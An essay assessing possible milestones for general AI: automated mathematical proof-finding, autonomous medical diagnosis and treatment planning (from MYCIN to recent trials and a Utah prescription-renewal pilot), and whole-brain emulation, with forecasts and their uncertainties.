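About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces all three withdrawals to a sign error in one argument and adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the results. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the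 results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the unformalised proofs.

Human checking will be slow, partly because some of the papers are very hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin".

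Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model has started to choose some of the problems it works on. But knowing which questions matter is much harder than posing thousands of them, and OpenAI decided which answers were significant enough to publish.

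Three more claims followed on 26 October. OpenAI released its proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle around, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so experts can examine both. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem behind Littman's graph, and implies that researchers can't find algorithms with c arbitrarily close to 1. If the disproof holds, Littman's line, which he considered a joke, was more realistic than he thought, although 3-SAT could still be intractable.

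The third claimed result is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe particles and forces, is mathematically sound. It would settle part of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't check it yet.

In November, GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) reported that AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of code. It links the claim to Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The claim should count as unconfirmed at least until other mathematicians have checked that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

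### Litt's bet

In March 2025 Litt bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best few papers of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts. Litt would judge the outcome, and he offered odds of 3 to 1, which are worth offering only if you are at least 75% sure of winning. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu 2025) gives narrower terms, under which AI must produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, with $100,000 of computing for each and no detailed mathematical guidance.

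Litt now expects to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his February 2026 statement that he had slowly updated his timelines over the previous year. He made it about six months before the ten proofs, so he was extrapolating from weaker results.

His comments to Epoch AI show that he had thought the main obstacle was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. He saw nothing special about mathematics in this respect. Once models could do software projects of that size, he would not be surprised if they also started to produce high-quality mathematical research.

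The results of 2026 don't obviously win the bet for Besiroglu yet, because the bet is about papers, and a very good paper does more than settle a question. In a September 2026 podcast, Litt says that models still lack intuition, theory building and the ability to identify the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026). In 2025 he also doubted that models could find difficult proofs, but his complaint is now mostly about choosing what to prove and understanding why it matters.

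### Cheap checking or general reasoning

Jacob Hilton, a theoretical AI alignment researcher, argues that AI may surpass people at mathematics years before it does at most other work. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after the 2025 Olympiad, he imagines a machine that could prove or disprove in a couple of hours any statement a human mathematician could settle in about ten years. He thought it plausible that such a machine would exist within four to eight years, while AI still did most office jobs worse than people.

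Hilton's main reason is that mathematics can be checked quickly and automatically. Board games and video games also have automatic scoring, and researchers built superhuman systems for them with relatively little effort. He thought mathematics also needed a way to generate suitable practice problems and a reliable translator from prose into formal code, and that both were within reach. Checking whether a machine has run a small business well takes months and is expensive, and Hilton thought that building the infrastructure to collect such feedback could put this kind of work two to five years or more behind mathematics.

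Hilton supported this with a revenue forecast. AI companies were earning around 0.01% of world GDP, and he extended OpenAI's projection of tenfold growth in four years for another four, which gave about 1% by 2033. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) both rely on unnamed sources, but their figures add up to roughly 0.1% of world GDP. If they are right, most of the growth that Hilton forecast for the first four years has happened in about one. That weakens his case for slow automation, but not his point about checking.

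He also deliberately left out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. One commenter thought this was a major omission, because a system that is superhuman at every task whose results are easy to check could probably also do much of the engineering needed to build its successor.

Those who disagree with Hilton think research mathematics draws on general reasoning, so a machine can't get very far ahead in mathematics alone. Litt's remark about six-month tasks is one version of this argument. Another is based on the Olympiad, where the winning models wrote their proofs in prose and their developers probably did not rely on Lean to train them. If a model can learn to judge informal proofs reliably, the same skill may help it judge software and other work that has no automatic checker.

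Logic links proofs to programming more directly, because under the Curry–Howard correspondence certain proofs are also programs. For example, a constructive proof that every number x has a larger prime y contains a method for computing y from x. A superhuman prover should therefore be a superhuman programmer, as long as someone can say exactly what the program has to do. Most people who want software can't do that, and Hilton expects tasks with vague goals to lag behind.

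The results of 2026 partly support each side. A general model produced the ten proofs, which fits Litt's view. But the 722 manuscripts averaged only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time per result, so the model didn't have to carry out anything like a six-month project. GeekWeek reports that many of the solutions combined ideas from distant branches of mathematics, using more knowledge than any one person has. A machine with that advantage may be able to skip the long work a human would need, in which case its success is weaker evidence of whether it can plan and carry out long work elsewhere.

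The Navier–Stokes work looks more like a large project. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work in total. But they also had a checker that showed when they had succeeded, which is the condition Hilton thinks makes mathematics special.

### Proof-finding as a trigger

August 2026 is a reasonable date for this milestone if counterexamples count, since OpenAI released Lean code for solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Someone who wants proofs of famous general claims can wait until experts finish assessing the October results. Proof-finding is easier to judge than translation or vision, where the verdict depended on which raters or photographs were used, because a computer can check a proof once people agree on a formal statement.

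If Hilton is right, the fact that proofs are easy to check also makes proof-finding poor evidence about AGI. Take the earlier example, with a 20% chance of AGI within 20 years, and suppose that proof-finding has a 90% chance of arriving in the next few years if AGI is that close. Someone who agrees with Hilton might give it a 70% chance even if AGI is further away, because being easy to check is enough. Reaching the milestone then raises the probability of AGI within 20 years from 20% to only 24%. Someone who thinks research mathematics needs general reasoning might say 20% instead of 70%, and for that person the probability of AGI rises to 53%. Neither could tell from the proof who is right. It would help more to see whether the model that found it is also improving quickly at work that nobody can check automatically.

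Proof-finding could be a late signal even on Hilton's view. A gap of two to five years, or somewhat more, between superhuman mathematics and broad automation might be long enough to write one of Ord's five-year books, but is probably too short to build a field like AI governance, which took about ten years. If the opposing view is right, the gap could be even shorter.

The milestone may be more useful as a sign that some safety work has become easier. Engineers already use proof assistants to verify safety and security properties of important software, including the core of the seL4 operating system and the permissions system at Amazon's cloud business. Machines that write such proofs could make this practical for much more software. Hilton also expects them to speed up the mathematical side of alignment research, and says AI is already helping with his own. However, a prover needs a precise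 statement to prove. When OpenAI announced its prover in 2022, one LessWrong reader objected that the hard part of alignment is finding the right definitions and deciding which theorems to prove, and this is still the least automated part of mathematics.

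## Autonomous medical diagnosis and treatment planning

Doctors have to apply a great deal of knowledge to evidence that is incomplete and sometimes wrong. They also plan over weeks or years, because the right next step depends on how the patient responded to the last one. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check, a treatment decision is hard to judge even afterwards, because a patient who recovers might have recovered without the treatment. If the decision harms the patient, somebody has to answer for it. A machine that could handle all this would seem to need fairly general abilities, which is presumably why Etzioni counted AI doctors among his canaries.

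The main steps in diagnosis and treatment planning are taking a history, ordering tests, making a diagnosis, choosing a treatment and following up. Suppose a woman complains of tiredness. Her doctor asks about her diet, her medicines and any bleeding, then orders a blood test, which shows that she is short of iron. Iron tablets would correct her blood count, but they could also hide a bleeding bowel tumour, so the doctor looks for the cause. Some weeks later, another test shows whether the plan is working. An AI system could be excellent at listing the causes of anaemia and still be unable to manage this patient.

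### MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It contained several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. One rule gave a strength of 0.7 to the conclusion that a bacterium was *Bacteroides* if it came from a normally sterile part of the body and had probably entered through the gut. When two rules with strengths a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.5 gave 0.85. It then chose drugs that were effective against the likely organisms and checked them against the patient's allergies and other conditions.

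*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1979) compared the computer program MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student all prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as a tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer program.

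Expert evaluators rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions as acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The hospital's own treatment got 57.5%, and the student got 30%. MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings out of 80. It also covered every treatable infection, as did three of the five faculty members. One of those three had the lowest approval of the five, while the two with the highest approval each missed an infection, so expert approval of a plan evidently differs from its effect on the patient.

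The evaluation covered only the choice of drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism. People had already questioned and examined the patients, run the tests and decided what to put in the summaries.

MYCIN never entered routine practice. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it, whether it would help patients, how much it would cost and how the law would treat it. Probably the largest obstacle was that hospitals had no electronic records the program could read. A doctor would have had to sit at a terminal connected to a large shared computer and type answers to its questions, which could take half an hour. People also disagreed about who would be responsible for bad advice.

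### Actors and published cases

Language models removed much of the need for manual data entry, because they can read ordinary notes and talk to patients. In its first major study, Google's language-model system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed patient actors by text and beat primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures of diagnosis and communication, according to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). The study tested history-taking and diagnosis much more than treatment.

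*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) extended AMIE to treatment and follow-up. These decisions are harder to grade than a diagnosis because two good doctors with the same information may choose different plans. The new version has one part that talks to the patient and another that searches 627 clinical guidelines, reads about six of them in full, writes four draft plans and merges them into one.

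Google's researchers tested AMIE on 100 invented cases, each with three visits. Actors played every patient twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India, without knowing which was which. Specialists considered AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 88% of first visits, compared with 74% for the physicians, but the difference was not significant at later visits. AMIE did best on precision, with treatment recommendations that were specific enough in 94% of first visits, compared with 67% for the physicians. Specific recommendations gave a drug, dose and duration rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic". The physicians did slightly better at avoiding unnecessary tests in follow-up visits, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

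This is the only study here in which a machine performed all five steps, but the conditions were artificial. Everyone communicated by text chat, so nobody could examine a patient or hear a cough. The physicians had to follow British guidelines although they practised elsewhere. The three visits were only a day or two apart, even when the scenario set them weeks apart, which made the case easier for the physicians to remember. Palepu and colleagues wrote that the results did not show AMIE was ready for clinical care. On a separate quiz about medicines, AMIE answered 57.9% of the harder questions correctly with reference material at hand, and the physicians answered 47.8% correctly. Neither score is reassuring for unsupervised prescribing.

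That year, Microsoft reported a larger lead over doctors on a narrower task. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name the disease. A language model with access to the case file reveals a finding only when asked for it.

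Microsoft's MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs how other models work on a problem. It makes one language model play five doctors, who keep a ranked list of diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to needless expense and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator asked about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

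| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, budget setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3, and the orchestrator mainly saved money. The fourfold lead over physicians also depends heavily on the test conditions. All 21 physicians were generalists, and they attempted only the 56 newest cases. They could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the answers were on the internet. In practice they would have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist.

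The set also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has a serious disease, a system that detects 90% of these cases and wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of everyone else will raise more than five false alarms for each case it correctly detects. Each false alarm may lead to scans, biopsies and worry. The puzzles also did not cover treatment, because they ended when the player named a disease.

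Researchers still test newer models on invented patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians, a clinical system called Doctorina and four general models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated consultations in Polish. The researchers recommend a trial of Doctorina in several real clinics next.

### Real patients

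Patients at an ordinary clinic first used AMIE, a conversational diagnostic AI, between April and November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 people with urgent-care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess, a teaching hospital in Boston, chatted with it up to five days before their visits. Google and the hospital ran the study. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it, but never had to. That is encouraging, though with only 100 conversations, the true rate at which a physician would need to step in could still be as high as 3%.

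Of the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician, AMIE had listed the eventual diagnosis among its first seven suggestions for 90%, and its top suggestion was right for 56%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated AMIE's plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The two sets of plans were not fully independent, because the clinicians had received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment. The clinicians had also seen the patient, while AMIE had only the chat. The study tested AMIE's history-taking and diagnosis on real patients, but its treatment plans were only rated afterwards, and neither patients nor clinicians saw them. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health.

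The largest studies tested a different arrangement, in which the clinician does the work and the AI checks it. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at each stage of a visit. A green mark means no concerns, yellow offers advice, and red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but is free to ignore.

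*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool, AI Consult, to half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent physicians who knew nothing about the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

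Clinicians made the final decisions, and at first they ignored more than 35% of the AI's critical warnings, as Sofi points out in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*. Two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had followed the alerts. This is some argument for letting the AI act on its own, though the study can't show what would have happened if it had. Clinicians who used the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each patient, compared with 13.0 for those who didn't, so the extra time may explain part of the improvement.

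*Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial of the same tool in the summer of 2026. PATH, a global health charity, sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation paid for it. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that the trial covered nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 clinics. Six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as deaths and symptoms that did not clear up, fell by 23%, but there were too few for the result to be statistically significant.

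An invented example shows why this is hard to measure. If treatment fails for 1% of patients and a tool lowers that to 0.77%, a trial with 5,000 patients in each group will see about 50 failures without the tool and 38 or 39 with it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about nine, so a gap of 11 or 12 is weak evidence that the tool helps. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial who works at PATH, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a more general form of this dilemma, in which researchers can measure either an outcome they can clearly attribute to the AI, such as a better plan, or one that matters more but has many other causes, such as death.

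Vyonne Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer, gave WEMU a good example of how an AI tool helps her. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold and had overlooked his high heart rate, until a yellow box prompted her to check his heart. The tool relied on her to listen to his chest with a stethoscope. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

Other randomised work is further from the milestone. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which ran through the Google Health app until May 2026, compares how well conversations with structured AI agents and with a simpler chatbot prepare patients to see a clinician. The clinician still makes the treatment plan.

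### Prescriptions in Utah

Machines have made a few narrow medical decisions on their own for years. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an insulin pump that adjusts part of a diabetic's dose every few minutes, and in 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The pump adjusts treatment without a clinician approving each change, but it can only control insulin.

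Utah has gone further with a system built on a language model. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the start-up Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medicines, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The AI reviews the patient's prescriptions and asks clinical questions, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI is supposed to handle that class alone.

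According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah granted the waiver through what ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history* calls a regulatory sandbox, which gives a company temporary relief from the rules while officials monitor the results.

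In the first five months, the AI was less independent than many headlines suggested. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every recommendation. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physician agreed in 91% of those. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered the referral overcautious in 31% of those cases. Without this review, about six or seven of every 100 requests would have been renewed when the physician wanted more information first, and about nine would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily. Some of these disagreements may be ordinary differences of opinion, since two physicians would not always have agreed either.

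Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement for the state's AI prescription pilot only after the state had made it. In April, the board asked for the pilot to be suspended (Constantin, July 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). It objected that renewing a prescription is a medical decision that requires someone to check for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the medicine has stopped working. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal, which means the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

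Even if the AI starts working alone, the state forbids it to begin or change a treatment. It can continue a clinician's plan or ask for help, so it would still be some way short of autonomous medical planning.

### Able to plan care, and allowed to

The studies differ a good deal in what they asked the AI to do and in who had the final word:

| Study | Patients | What the AI did | Who decided on real care |
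| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | Summaries of 10 past patients | Chose the first drugs | The hospital's doctors, beforehand |
| Nori and colleagues | 304 published cases | History, tests, diagnosis | Nobody, as the cases were over |
| Palepu and colleagues | Actors in 100 cases | All five steps | Nobody, as the patients were actors |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 98 clinic patients | History and diagnosis, with the rest on paper | Clinicians |
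| Korom and colleagues | 39,849 clinic visits | Checked the clinician's work | Clinicians |
| Utah pilot | People with existing prescriptions | Recommended renewal or referral | Physicians, in the first phase |

"An AI can plan a patient's care" can mean that it has the ability or that it has permission. AI had the ability in simulated text consultations by March 2025, when AMIE matched primary care physicians over three visits. Nobody has yet shown that AI can plan the full care of real patients. The closest attempt is the Boston study, where the clinicians' plans were still more practical. AI also does not yet have permission, except for narrow tasks such as adjusting insulin.

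Today's models may well be better planners than the ones in these studies, because clinical evidence takes so long to collect. The trial published in 2026 tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-4o scored 32%, and OpenAI's o3, released less than a year later, scored 60%. A better benchmark score doesn't prove that patients would do better, but anyone who waits for trial results will always be judging an older model.

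Regulators want evidence that patients are safe without a clinician checking each decision, but researchers can't collect that evidence until someone lets a machine work unchecked. A pilot that gradually reduces clinicians' checks is a sensible solution, but the first step still requires some trust. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases. The company had reviewed those cases itself, and they came from urgent care, which differs from renewing prescriptions for chronic illness.

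Liability is a separate obstacle that better models would not remove. A clinician who approves a plan is responsible for it. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, but Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, thinks its contract with Utah is unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures someone. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has called for a licensing system for medical AI.

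Whether a trigger worded as "AI doctors practise independently" is met depends on institutions as much as on technology. With the same technology, it could be met because one state short of doctors waives a rule, or go unmet for decades because nobody will insure the system. Neither event depends much on how near AGI is, so the trigger would provide little information about AI timelines. A trigger based on ability avoids this problem but can cause false alarms. A group that waited for a machine to match specialists at a medical decision could have started work in 1979, because of a program that handled only infections.

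Permission is still worth tracking if Tromp is right that the risk grows as people hand over control. The most useful figure from Utah would then be the share of renewals that no doctor looks at, which was zero in the first phase.

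## Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation is a way of building a machine, unlike translation, vision, proof-finding and medical planning, which are abilities. An emulation would get all its abilities at once from the brain it copied. It could arrive before other AI systems can follow a tangled line, or decades after they surpass people at everything. Because it is a separate route to machine intelligence, progress on it is weak evidence of how far the developers of language models have got.

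Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for emulation, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford. They proposed that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, given a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next. If they are right, emulation avoids the obstacle that Littman and Davis emphasised, that nobody knows how intelligence works. It still requires some neuroscience, because researchers have to know which features of a neuron matter before they can record them.

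### Scanning, translating and running a brain

The first of the roadmap's three steps is to scan the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, slice it and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The process destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop settled on slices 50 nanometres thick, with each pixel covering 5 by 5 nanometres.

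The second step turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, traces each fibre from one slice to the next and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. It must then work out from the images what each synapse does, including whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron and how strongly. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about chemistry, and in 2008 nobody knew whether shape alone would be enough to tell what a synapse does.

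The third step is to run the model. A computer has to hold the state of every part in memory and update it many times a second. The emulated brain also needs a simulated body and surroundings, but these take a tiny fraction of the computing power.

### How much detail a copy needs

An emulator for an old games console reproduces what the chips do with stored data without simulating the electrons inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains also have a level below which the details don't matter. If there is no such level, or if it is very deep, emulation may never be practical.

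*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates the computing power needed to emulate a brain at several levels of detail, and the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much. It gives two sets of dates, one extending the trend for supercomputers and the other the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
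| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| The firing of each neuron | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Chemical concentrations as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants expected one of the middle three rows to be enough. For the voltage row, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing about 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations a second. Adding the chemistry requires ten times as many compartments and about 100 chemicals tracked in each, which multiplies the total by 1,000.

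The middle rows differ by a factor of ten million, which moves the date by 25 years on the faster trend and 45 on the slower one. AI Impacts (2015) found an even wider range in other published estimates of the brain's computing power, from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second.

The newest estimates of the computing power needed are fairly low. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field from worms to humans. One of its reference models gives each neuron five compartments and needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, some 700 times fewer than the 2008 figure for a model that also tracks voltages. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis that builds on the report, lowers the estimate further. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it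 can skip more than 99.9% of the updates. The analysis estimates that a human emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the synapses in memory. Its calculations are rough, since the author relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for them. But the world had the equivalent of about 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, so computing power is no longer the obvious obstacle that Sandberg and Bostrom expected it to be.

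### What people have mapped

A roundworm has 302 neurons. A fruit fly has about 140,000, nearly 500 times as many. A mouse has about 70 million, 500 times as many as a fly, and a person has about 86 billion, about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. The worm's connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the cost for small animals such as flies at around $100 per neuron, but for rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the whole process would have to cost about one cent per neuron.

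Researchers had completed two fly connectomes by then. Another followed later that year, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it as a map of the complete male fly brain. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

The best-known result for the mouse covers one cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of neurons there and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, though the map had not been fully proofread when Schons wrote. A US government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

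Proofreading takes so long because software sometimes joins two neurons or splits one in half, and a person has to find the mistake. Experts proofreading a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours per neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Google's PATHFINDER program reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, which would still leave a year's work for nearly 2 million people. Schons thinks software will do almost all of this work within a few years.

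### From a wiring diagram to behaviour

A connectome doesn't determine what a brain does. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 10 units. One neighbour adds 12 and another subtracts 1, so it fires. If the second neighbour subtracted 4, the total would be 8 and the neuron would stay silent, although the wiring diagram would look the same. Researchers can tune such numbers in a model using recordings of living neurons, but the best recordings of the worm cover only about half of its neurons for a few minutes. This is a large part of why nobody has faithfully emulated the worm 40 years after the first connectome. The most advanced worm model can crawl, but it can't learn because its synapses never change.

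In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published the fly model that started the recent excitement. They gave every neuron in a fly connectome the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the signals spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as in a real fly. The model also reproduced part of grooming. But most of the simulated brain was silent during these tests, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

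In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company's claim that this was the first embodied whole-brain emulation with "multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that Eon had not released the connection between brain and body, which was the new part.

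Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that a few of the brain model's output neurons set the virtual fly's direction and speed or extend its mouthparts. Other software turns those few commands into movements of the body's 87 joints. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the copied brain can coordinate six legs. A separate model also supplies the activity of the visual neurons.

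The male connectome inspired a second wave of demonstrations that autumn, in which virtual flies played video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the demonstrations' source code and found that most lacked a working loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. He concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly.

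Neuron counts are even less reliable as a milestone. A trigger worded as "a simulation of every neuron in a human brain" would have gone off in 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of natural speed. But they had no human connectome, so they guessed the wiring from one researcher's MRI brain scan, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

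Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a much better test, training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers. If a fly has learned to avoid a certain smell, its emulation should avoid that smell too, while the emulation of an untrained fly shouldn't. No existing model comes close to passing. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. But he thinks researchers will combine data from many animals, so even that emulation might fail the test because it would represent a typical animal and lack any individual's memories.

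### Sandberg's forecast

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into a forecast. The model draws random values for everything uncertain, works out when emulation would arrive and repeats this 100,000 times. In each run

arrival = the latest of (computers ready, scanning ready, neuroscience ready)

The inputs are these:

- The level of detail varies around the voltage row in the table above and determines how much computing power an emulation needs.
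- The budget for the computer is between $1 million and $1 billion.
- Computing power per dollar follows a curve that fits past data but eventually levels off.
- Serious research on scanning begins at some point within 30 years and then takes about 10 years, give or take 10.
- The neuroscience begins at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years.

If computers are ready in 2050, scanning in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055, for example, emulation arrives in 2055.

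In half of the model's successful runs, emulation arrives by 2064, and in the middle half it arrives between 2053 and 2080. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4% of successful runs. In 20% of all runs, computers never become good enough for emulation, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 in the model is about 40%.

Sandberg then swapped the historical data on computer prices for another dataset:

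| | Main dataset | Alternative dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median year, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Chance before 2040, if it arrives | 2.4% | 10% |
| Runs in which it never arrives | 20% | 51% |
| Computers are last to be ready | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning is last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience is last | 35% | 51% |

The median moves by only five years, which makes the forecast look more robust than it is. The chance of an early arrival quadruples, and the chance that emulation never arrives more than doubles. The most likely bottleneck also changes from computers to neuroscience. The neuroscience estimate is not based on any data, and Sandberg described the model as largely a combination of his own guesses. The model is still useful for showing which guesses matter.

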